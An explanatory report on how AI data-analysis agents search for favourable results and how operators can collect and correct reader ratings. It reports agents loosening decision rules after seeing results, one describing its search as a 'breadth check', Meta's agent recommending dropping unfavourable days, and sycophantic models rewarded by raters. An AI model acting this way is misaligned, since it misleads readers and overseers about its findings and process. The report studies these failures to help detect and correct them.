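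An agent can also change its conclusions without changing its estimates. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran two agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the immigration question. A stated anti-immigration belief had no detectable effect on the estimates or the conclusions. When told to favour results that matched the hypothesis, Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2. Its estimates hardly changed, with the average share that were significantly negative going from 19% to 26%, a difference within the margin of error. Codex's conclusions barely changed, going from 3 supportive runs to 5.

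Alizadeh and colleagues attribute much of Claude Code's shift to missing decision rules. Without the instruction, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, for example that at least four of six estimates had to be negative and significant. With the instruction, only eight did. But a written rule cannot have been much protection by itself. With the instruction, 18 runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have ended in support too. In some of them the agent loosened the criterion or added a new one after seeing the results, which a rule can prevent only if the agent is unable to change it later.

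The position paper *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) describes two agents that analysed the same American health survey, one with the goal of linking vitamin D to less depression and the other with the goal of finding no link. The first reported that depression scores fell by 0.0045 points for each extra unit of vitamin D in the blood, a significant result. The second reported no association, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0050 to 0.0060. The two reports sound contradictory, but a reader with both sets of figures would see that the results are compatible, because the first agent's estimate lies inside the second agent's interval. The reader would also see that the effect is tiny if it exists.

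Meta has an agent that helps its staff analyse A/B tests of its products. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that the people running these tests want positive results, and that in a number of sessions the agent tried to produce them, for example by recommending that staff remove the readings from unfavourable days. The researchers do not say how common this was. They note that adding a metric or time window used to take an analyst hours and now takes seconds, so nothing slows the search for a positive result. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or dates, exclusions made after the fact, and tests that someone extended after seeing the results.

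### Rerunning the agent on other data

An operator can wipe an agent's memory and make it do the job again, which is not possible with a human analyst. Gunsilius and colleagues use this in a method they call selective replay, which corrects a p-value for the agent's search. The method estimates how much more often the agent would choose the same analysis when that analysis happens to look good.

In one test, GPT-6-Luna received the immigration data and a request for the most compelling finding. It ran the same regression on six survey questions and chose the one with the clearest estimate (p = 0.0123). It described its look at the other questions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". To check this, the researchers ran the agent's saved code on random subsets of the countries and sorted the subsets by whether the p-value was 0.0123 or less. They then started the agent afresh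 on 500 subsets of each kind. It chose the same analysis 79 times (15.8%) on the subsets with small p-values and 32 times (6.4%) on the others.

Write u for the original p-value, a₁ for the rate at which the agent chose the analysis again when it looked good, and a₀ for the rate when it did not. The corrected p-value is:

u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀) = (0.0123 × 0.158) / (0.0123 × 0.158 + 0.9877 × 0.064) ≈ 0.030

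This is the expected share of small p-values, if there were no real effect, among the datasets on which the agent would report this analysis. If the agent chose the analysis equally often whether or not its p-value was small, the formula would return the original p-value. Here the p-value more than doubled but stayed below 0.05. The analysis had an m-value of 0.23, which is unremarkable. The two measures disagree because an agent can search for significance and still end up with a typical estimate.

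In simulated trials with no real effects, selective replay cut the false positive rate from 98% to about 5%. It also reduced power. When the researchers added a modest real effect, the corrected test detected it 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test chosen in advance.

The method also needs a lot of computation, taking 640 reruns per report to reach that 5%. In about a fifth of those cases, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method gave no corrected estimate. The method assumes that the operator can divide the data into independent units, which would be hard for neighbouring parts of one city. It also corrects only for the search, so it doesn't fix an unfair comparison.

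Some agents try to correct for their own search through specifications. On data about minimum wages and employment, GPT-6.1-Sol counted the 26 specifications it had run and applied a refinement of the Bonferroni correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Selective replay gave a p-value of 0.053. The agent's count was a poor basis for a correction because it depended on the data. In reruns on subsets of the data, the agent counted from 6 to 194 tests. A valid correction has to cover the analyses that the agent would have reported if the data had looked different, and the log of a single run does not contain those. In the simulated trials, four models often corrected for multiple tests but never gave the corrected p-value as their headline finding.

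### How ratings might steer the search

None of these studies trained an agent on reader ratings, so what follows is an inference. Suppose readers of transport reports give higher ratings when a report finds that cheaper fares help. Training would then reinforce whatever led the agent to such findings. That could include looking for confounds only when an estimate is disappointing, as the pro-immigration agent did, or preferring a measure that tends to give the popular answer. Ratings that favour one conclusion could therefore influence an agent's choices much as a stated belief did in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. A reward model given only finished reports could not distinguish a finding that the agent searched for from one that it didn't.

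Ratings might pull the agent only weakly towards the popular answer, since newer models ignored the beliefs that researchers assigned to them and ratings depend on much besides the conclusion. But a preference acquired in training would be harder to find and remove than a belief in a prompt. A reasonable precaution is to have the agent analyse shuffled data before and after training. There is nothing to find in shuffled data, so its reports should not lean towards the popular answer. If they lean further towards it after training, the ratings are a likely cause.

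### What to publish and what to keep

The remedy that all of these methods rely on is a record of the work. For each report, an analysis agent should publish:

- the question, the main outcome and the rule for deciding what counts as support, with proof that they date from before the agent saw any results;
- the prompts, the name and version of the model, and code that runs from the raw data to the reported figures;
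- every specification that the agent fitted, with its estimate and standard error, including the ones it discarded;
- the reason for choosing the reported specification;
- the most serious attempts to refute the finding, and how they turned out.

Bertran and colleagues call for publishing prompts and the spread of results alongside code and data. Fa and Culjak propose publishing attempts to refute a finding, which they argue an agent can now produce as easily as the finding itself.

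The operator should also keep the full transcript, including commands, outputs and error messages, even if privacy or confidentiality prevents publication. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues found that some agents wrote confident reports with entirely invented results, and that others recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. Their AI auditor needed the transcripts to check the reported numbers against what the code had produced. Experts who audit a report later will also need its transcript.

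Software should write this record, because an agent's own account can be wrong, as the "breadth check" shows. Meta's system offers a partial model. Its report template rejects any table or figure that the agent cannot trace to the output of an approved tool. This proves that a number came from real code, but not how many other numbers the agent looked at first. The log also has to cover every run, because an operator who runs the agent ten times and publishes the best report has made a selection that none of the ten separate logs would show.

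Few lay readers will open a list of 100 specifications, so the report itself needs a summary. For the bus fares, it might read: "We ran 100 analyses. Employment rose in 58 of them and fell in 42, and the rise reported here is among the five largest." The report will probably get fewer thumbs-ups with this summary, so the operator should build it into the template, where training on ratings can't remove it.

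## Collecting ratings and comments, and correcting for who responds

An operator collecting readers' reactions has to decide what to ask, when to ask, whom to ask, and whether to show readers how others voted. These decisions can change the approval rate of the same report by tens of percentage points, and training often aims to increase that rate.

### Thumbs, stars, pairs and questions

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is the easiest feedback for readers to give because it takes a second, but the operator can't tell from a thumbs-down what the reader disliked. Star ratings can separate a tolerable report from an excellent one, but people use the scale differently, so one reader's three stars may mean the same as another's four.

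With either format, an average based on a few votes can be badly misleading. When Wikipedia let readers rate its articles, the top-rated one at one point was the obscure "VAD 43 MRC Klang Chapter", with 4.9 stars out of 5, according to The Wikipedian's *This Wikipedia Article Is Not Yet Rated*. A standard remedy is to add imaginary votes at the usual approval rate. Suppose 70% of all votes on an agent's reports are positive, and the operator adds 14 thumbs up and 6 thumbs down to each report. A report with three thumbs up out of three then scores 17/23, or 74%, and no longer ranks above the bus-fare report, which has 60 out of 80 and also scores 74%.

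Paired comparisons avoid the problem of different standards, because a harsh reader and a generous one can agree on which of two reports is better. They are also common training data for reward models. But few people will read two full reports on bus fares to compare them, so pairs suit short items such as summaries or charts.

Specific questions, like those suggested earlier for lay readers, give the most usable answers. Wikipedia's later feedback form asked whether readers had found what they were looking for, which anyone can answer. But each added question takes time, and some readers will give up.

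Asking for ratings and comments together can also change the answers. *Framing Feedback* (Hicks, Pandey and colleagues, 2016) describes peer assessment experiments in which learners reviewed each other's work. Adding a numeric scale to the written review form led to reviews that contained more explanation but were of lower quality. An operator could test whether the same happens with reports by showing some readers only a rating button and others only a comment box.

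### When and where to ask

It is better to ask readers about clarity right after they read a report, while they still remember where they got lost, and about usefulness a month later. Fewer will respond to the later questions, but some of those who do will have used the report. For example, a council official who quoted its bus-fare estimate in a meeting may have heard a good objection to it.

The position of the form also affects who responds. Wikipedia first put its form at the end of each article, where it got little use. The Signpost's *Technology report* (2012) describes a trial of other positions, including one fixed to the corner of the screen. A form at the end of a report collects votes mainly from people who finished it, who probably liked it more than those who gave up. A form that is always visible also collects votes from people who have read only the headline. If the operator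 moves the form between two versions of the agent, approval may change even if the reports are no better or worse.

### Satisfied and dissatisfied readers respond at different rates

Suppose 10,000 people read a report and 60% of them are satisfied with it. If 4% of the satisfied readers and 1% of the dissatisfied ones vote, the operator receives:

6,000 × 0.04 = 240 thumbs up

4,000 × 0.01 = 40 thumbs down

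The approval rate is 240/280, or 86%, which is 26 points too high. A larger readership would not reduce the error. With 100,000 readers, the operator would get 2,400 thumbs up and 400 thumbs down, which is still 86%.

If the operator knew the two response rates, inverse weighting would correct the error. Each vote counts as one divided by the response rate of the people who cast that kind of vote. A thumbs-up then stands for 1/0.04 = 25 readers and a thumbs-down for 1/0.01 = 100:

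(25 × 240) / (25 × 240 + 100 × 40) = 6,000 / 10,000 = 60%

The difficulty is that the votes do not reveal the response rates. All of these situations produce 240 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down from 10,000 readers:

| Readers who are satisfied | Satisfied readers who vote | Dissatisfied readers who vote |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 4% | 1% |
| 86% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 2.7% | 4% |

There are three unknowns, the share of satisfied readers and the two response rates, but only two vote counts, so the operator can't work out from the votes alone which row is true. The only certainty is that at least 240 readers were satisfied and at least 40 were not, so the true share of satisfied readers could be anything from 2.4% to 99.6%.

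The direction of the error can vary. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed language model whose raw ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were good, while a corrected estimate was 83%. They say users are far more likely to leave feedback because something broke than because it delighted them. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, surveyed 5,400 users of a Yahoo internet radio service. About 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. If readers of reports behave like these listeners, ratings will under-represent the many people who thought a report was just all right.

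### Correcting by group

Part of the error may arise because some kinds of readers vote more than others, and the operator can sometimes observe which kind a reader is. Suppose 2,000 of a report's 10,000 readers ride the bus. Among riders, 5% vote, and 90% of their votes are positive. Among the other readers, 0.5% vote, and half of their votes are positive. The operator receives 100 votes from riders and 40 from everyone else, and 110 of the 140 (79%) are positive. Weighting each group's approval rate by its share of the readership gives 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%.

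This method, called post-stratification, works if the voters in each group are typical of that group. It fails if satisfied bus riders in a group vote more often than dissatisfied ones, because the problem of the three unknowns then recurs within that group.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested how much approval rates are distorted when some users are more likely to vote than others. They took a public collection of chatbot answers, treated GPT-4's scores as the true quality, and simulated users whose chance of voting depended on the topic and on whether they were satisfied. Across a wide range of simulated biases, the raw approval rate was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. Statistical models that grouped the answers by topic, with only vague assumptions about response rates, were still off by 22 to 33 points. A model that started with rough estimates of those rates was off by 4 to 13 points.

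Operators need data other than the votes to estimate response rates. Morandi and Viswanathan say that operators can estimate them from how often thumbs up arrive and how heavily thumbs down outweigh them, but those figures are not response rates. In the example above, 2.4% of all readers give a thumbs up, while the response rate among satisfied readers is 4%. An operator who mistook 2.4% for the response rate would give each thumbs up a weight of about 42 and conclude that all 10,000 readers were satisfied.

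### Prompting a random sample

The best source of ratings is a random sample of readers whom the operator asks directly. Marlin and colleagues did something similar with users of a radio service, who could rate any song as it played. In 2006 the researchers asked each participant to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Scores of four and five out of five were many times rarer among these ratings than among those the same people had volunteered for songs on the list.

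When a participant had rated the same song both ways, the two ratings usually agreed, so the gap came from which songs people had rated before, not from changed opinions. Some of the gap came from which songs they had heard, since the service played songs to suit each user's taste. Similarly, a random sample of people who opened the bus-fare report can't show what people put off by its headline would have thought of it.

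Suppose the operator picks 500 of the 10,000 readers at random and asks, "Were you satisfied with this report?" If 300 answer and 180 say yes, the estimate is 60%, with a typical chance error of about three points. The 200 who didn't answer could differ from those who did. If all of them were satisfied, the share among the 500 would be 76%, and if none were, it would be 36%. That range is wide, but far narrower than 2.4% to 99.6%. Asking 5,000 people instead of 500 would not narrow it unless a larger proportion answered. A 60% response rate is optimistic for a web page, so the operator may need to keep the question very short, offer a small payment, or follow up with some of the people who didn't answer.

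Once the operator knows that about 60% of readers were satisfied, it can calculate the response rates from the ordinary votes. Of the 6,000 satisfied readers, 240 voted (4%), and of the other 4,000, 40 voted (1%). The operator can use these rates to correct the votes on similar reports that had no sample. The rates may not hold for a report on a more divisive subject, so the operator should repeat the sampling from time to time and across topics.

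An operator can also use the sample to test a reward model. Marlin and colleagues fitted their models to ratings that users had volunteered and tested them on ratings of randomly chosen songs. Models that allowed for people's opinion of a song to affect whether they rated it predicted the test ratings considerably better than models that ignored this effect. An operator who tested the reward model only on more volunteered ratings would not learn whether it predicts the opinions of readers who don't volunteer ratings.

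Letting everyone respond is still useful because a sample of 500 is unlikely to include the one resident who knows that a factory closed. An operator can open the comment box to everyone and calculate the approval rate only from the sample.

The operator's software should set the wording, position and timing of the rating request, and the agent should have no control over them. If the agent writes the page on which the form appears, training could teach it to ask for a vote right after the most pleasing chart, or to ask only readers who "found this useful".

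### Showing or hiding earlier votes

Visible votes help people decide which reports to read, and visible comments can show them what a useful comment looks like. A commentary on Wikipedia's feedback form, *edit by edit an article feedback tool gets firmly tested* (2013), argues that readers write better comments when they can see other people's and when the form offers an example, such as "This article needs a picture."

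The disadvantage is that people who see earlier votes no longer vote independently. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) measured this effect on a social news site where users vote on each other's comments. Popular comments might get more votes because they are better, so the researchers changed ratings at random. MIT News reported that the experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments.

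Artificially raising a comment's rating made the next person who saw it 32% more likely to give it a positive vote, so a 10% chance would become about 13%. The advantage accumulated, and these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average. Lowering a rating attracted some extra negative votes but even more positive ones, so it did not have the opposite effect.

Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, describes the result as path dependence, meaning a final score depends partly on which votes came first. If the first votes were random, this would mostly add noise to an agent's training, and the noise would average out over many reports. But a report's first readers may often be subscribers who already like the agent's work or agree with its usual conclusions, and visible votes would then give their tastes extra weight.

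Positive herding appeared for stories on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, information technology, general news or entertainment. Nobody knows why, so it is hard to predict whether herding would affect a report on bus fares, which could count as either politics or economics. Duncan Watts, a Microsoft researcher who did not take part in the study, asked whether the upward bias was specific to that site.

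Telling readers to ignore the vote count would probably not solve the problem. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral suggests that seeing other people's appreciation of something can change how we feel about it. Hiding the votes until a reader has voted is safer. If the operator wants to display them to everyone else, the randomly sampled readers can see a version of the page without them.

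### Fake and organised votes

Some people have a stake in how a report scores. A transport department might want the bus-fare report to look popular, and a taxi company might want the opposite. Aral warned in 2013 that marketers and political operatives could exploit herding by making things look popular. On the site he and his colleagues studied, fake praise would have worked better than fake criticism, because readers tended to correct unfair negative votes but add their own positive votes to positive ones.

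Inverse weighting can make fake votes more damaging. For the earlier report with 240 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, adding 100 fake thumbs down would lower the raw approval rate from 86% to 63%. If each thumbs-down has a weight of 100, the fake votes count as 10,000 dissatisfied readers, and the corrected rate falls from 60% to 30%. The operator therefore has to remove fake votes before applying any weights.

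A random sample is much harder to manipulate, because an attacker cannot choose to be in it. If 100 fake visitors join the 10,000 real ones, about five of the 500 prompts will reach them. Even if all five answer, satisfaction falls only from 60% to about 59%. An attacker would need thousands of fake visitors to make a large difference.

The usual precautions for open votes are to allow one vote per account, ignore votes from accounts created just before voting, and look for bursts of votes from one place. A burst may be fraud, but it can also happen when a statistician posts a sound criticism of the report and hundreds of real people follow the link and agree. Those votes don't represent the readership, but the criticism may be the most valuable response the report receives. The operator should keep votes from a burst out of training until someone has found out what caused it.

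### What happened when Wikipedia asked its readers

Wikipedia tested reader feedback on its articles for several years. In late 2011, the Wikimedia Foundation began developing a version of the Article Feedback Tool that invited readers to leave a comment. Volunteer editors could mark each comment as useful, resolved, inappropriate or needing no action. By January 2013, the tool was on about 400,000 English articles, a tenth of the total, and readers were posting about 4,100 responses a day (*Article Feedback v5*, 2013).

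When editors assessed a sample of the comments blind, 40% were judged useful by at least two editors. On popular articles the figure was under 25%, which suggests that an agent's most widely read reports may attract its least useful comments.

The tool failed because comments arrived faster than editors could handle them. About 90 editors a day helped moderate, and they handled only 11.5% of comments within a month. In a discussion in February 2013, 63% of about 175 English-language editors opposed putting the form on most articles, and German editors voted against it by a similar margin. The foundation removed the tool from the English and French sites in March 2014, although 70% of survey respondents, most of them readers, had liked it.

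Wikimedia Foundation's *Article feedback/Version 5/Report* puts the average share of useful posts at 12% across the English, French and German trials. This understates how helpful readers were, because editors on the English site never reviewed about 560,000 of the 672,000 comments. They marked about 65,000 as useful or resolved, which is 10% of all comments but more than half of those they reviewed. Editors may have chosen the more promising comments to review, so the true share of useful comments probably lies between those two figures, as the blind assessment also suggests.

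An analysis agent's operator can sort comments with little effort by having a language model read every one, which Wikipedia could not do in 2013. Someone still has to check whether a plausible comment is true, so the operator should decide how many comments to invite based on how many people are available to check them.

Larry Sanger, who co-founded Wikipedia, still argues that it should let the public rate its articles. But he also says that likes and votes on other large sites measure popularity and interest, and are not presented as measures of whether something is well founded. Similarly, the developers of Wikipedia's Article Feedback Tool listed greater reader engagement among its benefits, but only readers' written comments could be used to correct an article.

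### How much a written comment adds

Readers can use a comment to explain what is wrong. In their tests with planted errors, Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much the complaint explained. The table shows how much each kind of complaint raised the share of errors repaired, in percentage points.

| Complaint | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how to fix the error | +9 | +32 |
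| Names the problem but not the fix | +6 | +17 |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | +3 | +10 |

The complaint in the bottom row gave the model about as much information as a thumbs-down, and an explanation gave about three times as much. Real comments will be less reliable than these complaints, which were written by a language model that always had correct information about the error.

Training on comments from real users has had more mixed results. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for complaints in two large collections of chat logs, such as a request to label the y-axis of a plot. They had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each answer that users had complained about, one using the complaint and one from the original request alone. For each collection, they trained two small models on each set of new answers separately, which gave four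 comparisons between the two sets.

On MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions, using the complaints improved scores in three of four comparisons and made no real difference in the fourth. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users, it lowered scores in all four, in the worst case from 51.7 to 31.8.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame disappointing results like these on the way researchers measure improvement. In their real conversations, comments helped the larger model resolve more complaints. But when only the repair made with a comment worked, their AI judge usually preferred the one made without it. In the answers with planted errors, repairs made without a comment focused more on tone and formatting, which the judge seemed to favour. GPT-4 scored the models in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, so it may also have favoured polish over substance.

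Biased judging probably isn't the whole explanation, because GPT-4 scored both of the tests with the same instructions and the complaints helped on one of them. Three other differences may matter as much:

- Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each comment to repair the answer it was about, and did no training. A comment can be right about one answer and teach the wrong general lesson.
- They first removed complaints that reflected one user's wishes, such as asking for a vegan version of a pasta recipe. Only 47.9% of the complaints remained. Liu and colleagues trained on both kinds, and they suggest that a model that learns to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.
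- Software picked out the complaints for training. In conversations that Liu and colleagues had labelled by hand, only about 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback really were, and it found only 36% of the feedback there.

Their count of resolved complaints is also a limited measure for statistical reports, because it includes any complaint where the new answer did what the user asked, whether or not the user was right. A reader who is sure that cheap buses create jobs may complain that the report is too cautious, and an agent that resolved every complaint would remove the caution.

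Positive feedback also needs checking. Liu and colleagues found that it was rare, and that in one of the collections, many of the prompts that led to it came from users trying to get a model to break its safety rules, who praised it when it complied.

The two experiments together favour using comments to correct individual reports first, and training only on corrections that have passed a check.

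### Turning a comment into a checked correction

Suppose a resident writes under the bus-fare report: "You compared us with Northside, but the big factory there shut that year. My brother worked there." An operator could handle the comment as follows.

1. Save it with the version of the report and the passage it refers to. If the reader has not explained how they know, ask.
2. Sort it. A language model can separate factual claims and objections to the method from requests for a different tone or a shorter text. For each one, it should ask whether acting on it would improve the report for other readers. When people checked 165 such decisions in the study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, they agreed with 86%, so a person should look at a sample of the rejected comments.
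3. Group it with other comments that make the same point. Ten people repeating a rumour do not make it true, so the size of the group should affect only how soon someone looks into it.
4. Restate it as a claim that could turn out to be false: "Northside's largest factory closed during the study period, and this reduced employment there."
5. Check the claim against a source other than the reader, such as company filings or local employment records. The agent that wrote the report should not be the only judge of whether it made a mistake.
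6. Decide how to change the analysis before seeing what the change does to the result. Here the operator might exclude every neighbourhood, on either side of the comparison, that lost an employer above a certain size.
7. Rerun the analysis, add the new specification to the public log, and check that the revision has not damaged anything else in the report. The people who checked repaired answers for Don-Yehiya and colleagues said they could not guarantee this, even for chat answers, so software should compare every number in the two versions.
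8. Publish the correction with the old and new estimates, and tell the reader what happened. If the check did not support the claim, publish the reason for leaving the report alone.

Deciding on the change in advance protects against selective scrutiny, which readers can introduce just as the agents with assigned beliefs did. If most readers welcome the finding that cheaper fares raise employment, they will object mainly when a report finds no effect, and the published findings will drift towards what readers wanted. Applying the same rule to every neighbourhood reduces this problem within one report. To reduce it across reports, the operator can also check a random sample of the reports that nobody complained about.

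Suppose that excluding the affected neighbourhoods reduces the estimated rise in employment from 2% to 0.5%, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The operator can then pair the original report with the corrected one for training, and mark the corrected one as better because its comparison is fairer. An AI judge should not be allowed to reverse that label, since it might prefer the more confident original. The operator can also use comments that failed the check, by pairing the unchanged report with a version revised to follow the mistaken comment and marking the unchanged one as better. This teaches the agent to act on a comment only when the evidence supports it.

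## How length, citations and agreeable conclusions raise ratings

A reader may prefer one report to another because of its analysis, but also because of its length, references, tone or a conclusion the reader already believed. An operator can estimate how much these features contribute by measuring them in both reports and checking how well the differences predict readers' votes.

### The Bradley-Terry model with features

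The formula given earlier for turning two scores into a predicted choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between the scores matters. To allow for other influences, add a term for each feature:

P(readers prefer A to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Here s_A and s_B are the scores, z₁ is how much A exceeds B on the first feature, such as length, and γ₁ is a coefficient estimated from the votes. If the feature is length and γ₁ is positive, the longer item wins more often than you would expect from the scores alone.

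LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applies this method to Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. It defines the length advantage as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. A 3,000-word report therefore has an advantage of 2,000/4,000 = 0.5 over a 1,000-word report, and a report twice as long as its rival always has an advantage of 1/3. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their coefficients are comparable. This is usually done by dividing each feature by its standard deviation, which makes one unit roughly a typical gap between two answers.

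Suppose the coefficient for length is 0.334, and two answers have equal scores and differ only in length. An answer with a one-unit advantage in length should win σ(0.334), or about 58% of votes, and one with a two-unit advantage should win 66%. The effect is smaller for answers that are already far ahead or behind. A one-unit advantage adds about seven percentage points for an answer that would otherwise win 70% of votes, but about one point for an answer that would otherwise win 95%.

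### Length, formatting and tone

The figure of 0.334 comes from *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025). They ran a version of Chatbot Arena for AI models that search the web and cite what they find, and collected 12,652 votes on 13 models in seven weeks. Users preferred longer answers for every kind of request, but the coefficient for simple factual questions was only 0.156, which corresponds to winning 54% of votes. Someone who wants a date or a name probably has little use for three more paragraphs, whereas a statistical report has no such natural limit on its length.

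On the original site, LMSYS found that length mattered much more than formatting. The table shows its coefficients with and without length in the model.

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | not included | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

When the model leaves out length, the coefficient for lists more than triples. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. The same can happen with any feature the operator forgets to measure.

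Tone matters too. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. They lost even to very negative answers, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. These are raw percentages, so differences in length or quality may explain part of the pattern. People who want jokes and stories from a chatbot may also have different tastes from people who read transport reports. But careful statistical reports are normally neutral, so an operator should check whether that tone loses votes.

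### Citations that do not support the claim

Search Arena's users also preferred answers with more citations. The coefficient was 0.209, so a one-unit advantage corresponds to winning 55% of votes. The effect was largest for requests for analysis. It was not statistically significant for requests for practical guidance, such as help with debugging, where users can often test the advice.

To check whether more citations meant better evidence, Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations, roughly 100 for each of eight kinds of request. They used a language model to split each answer into claims and judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, and each corresponds to winning about 57% of votes. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

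Most of the irrelevant citations were plausible. Some sources covered a related subject, and some claims went slightly further than their source. A user would have to open the link and compare the source with the claim to notice, and these results suggest that most users did not. An agent trained on such votes could gain as much from a loosely related reference as from one that supports the claim, and loosely related references are easier to find. The operator can remove this incentive by having software check every citation before publication, much as the researchers did.

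Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and, leaving out ties, agreed with the users 68% of the time. Random voting would have produced 50% agreement, so the votes were not random. But this does not show that the users chose the more accurate answers, since experts may also like long, well-referenced answers. Miroyan and colleagues treat the votes as personal preferences and do not claim that the winning answer is correct.

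They also warn that their analysis is purely correlational. Long answers with many citations may win because they contain more useful information. One model won 63.9% of its contests when it could draw on a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount. It cited more sources with the large amount, but it also had more material to use.

An operator can test whether length itself wins votes by writing a long and a short version of a report, with the same analysis and information in both, and asking randomly chosen readers which they prefer. With 600 votes, the typical chance error is about two percentage points, so a true preference of 58% for the longer version would stand out clearly from 50%.

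### How people rate AI that agrees with them

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence that people reward agreement. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. The researchers took 15,000 human choices between chatbot answers, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and fitted a model much like the one above. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although people also rewarded truthfulness.

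Sharma and colleagues then tested 266 common misconceptions. For each, they wrote a convincing sycophantic answer that agreed with the misconception and a truthful one that explained the mistake. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the truthful answer, but less often when the misconception was harder to spot. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, also usually scored the truthful answer higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. When the truthful answer corrected the misconception without explaining it, the reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher 95% of the time across all the misconceptions. An agent that corrects a popular belief should therefore explain why the belief is wrong.

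The crowd workers did not necessarily hold the misconceptions themselves, so their choices show more about how persuasive false answers can be than about how much people enjoy agreement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) later tested agreement directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, using two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants read about a personal conflict in which most observers thought the narrator was in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses about 9% higher, trusted the sycophantic AI more, and became more convinced that they, or the narrator, had been right.

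In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, each with one of four versions of the same AI model. The versions differed only in their instructions. In a separate automated test, a simulated user kept pressing each version to accept a wrong answer. The table shows how often each version was still correct at the end, and how much higher participants rated it, on five-point scales, than the accuracy-first version.

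| Instructions | Correct under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | baseline for comparison | baseline for comparison |
| None | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be mildly agreeable | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Be strongly agreeable | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The accuracy-first version got the lowest ratings, although it had instructions to stay respectful. But making the model more agreeable than usual did not raise its ratings above the ordinary version's, perhaps because the ordinary version already agreed with people so often. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether participants disliked the disagreement itself or the way the AI expressed it. If the problem was tone, an operator could fix it without changing any findings.

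People can also find flattery excessive. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) reports an experiment in which trust and perceived competence rose as responses went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when the responses became openly sycophantic.

This limit may protect readers of published reports less than users of chatbots. Everyone reads the same report, so it cannot flatter each reader individually, but it can reach the conclusion that most of them already hold. Few readers will recognise that as flattery. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people on political topics, such as gun rights and abortion (Tech Policy Press, *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*). Participants viewed chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots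 that challenged them as highly biased. An operator who asks readers whether a report was biased may therefore learn mostly whether they agreed with it.

In the same experiments, people enjoyed the agreeable chatbots because the chatbots validated them, but a one-sided choice of facts made their views more extreme. A report might therefore win some goodwill by taking its readers' concerns seriously, without slanting the evidence.

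### Reading numbers that contradict a belief

Experiments in which people interpret a table of results are closer to statistical reports than conversations about opinions are. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, gave British participants made-up data on German towns. Some of the towns had relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms, and the table showed how many towns had seen support for Islamic extremism rise or fall.

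| | Support rose | Support fell |
|---|---|---|
| Rules relaxed | 181 | 61 |
| Rules unchanged | 87 | 17 |

Support rose in 75% of the towns that relaxed the rules and in 84% of the others, so the data suggest that relaxing them reduced extremism. The large number in the first cell can give the opposite impression. Other participants saw a version in which the correct answer was that extremism had increased.

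In the second of two experiments, the researchers compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarian attitudes. Among high scorers, 64% answered correctly when the data showed an increase and 31% when the data showed a decrease. Low scorers showed the opposite pattern, at 47% and 66%, though that difference could be due to chance. Participants then saw the same table with percentages in each cell. This nearly closed the gap among high scorers, with 64% answering correctly for an increase and 62% for a decrease. In the first experiment, a written explanation of how to calculate the percentages had helped only slightly.

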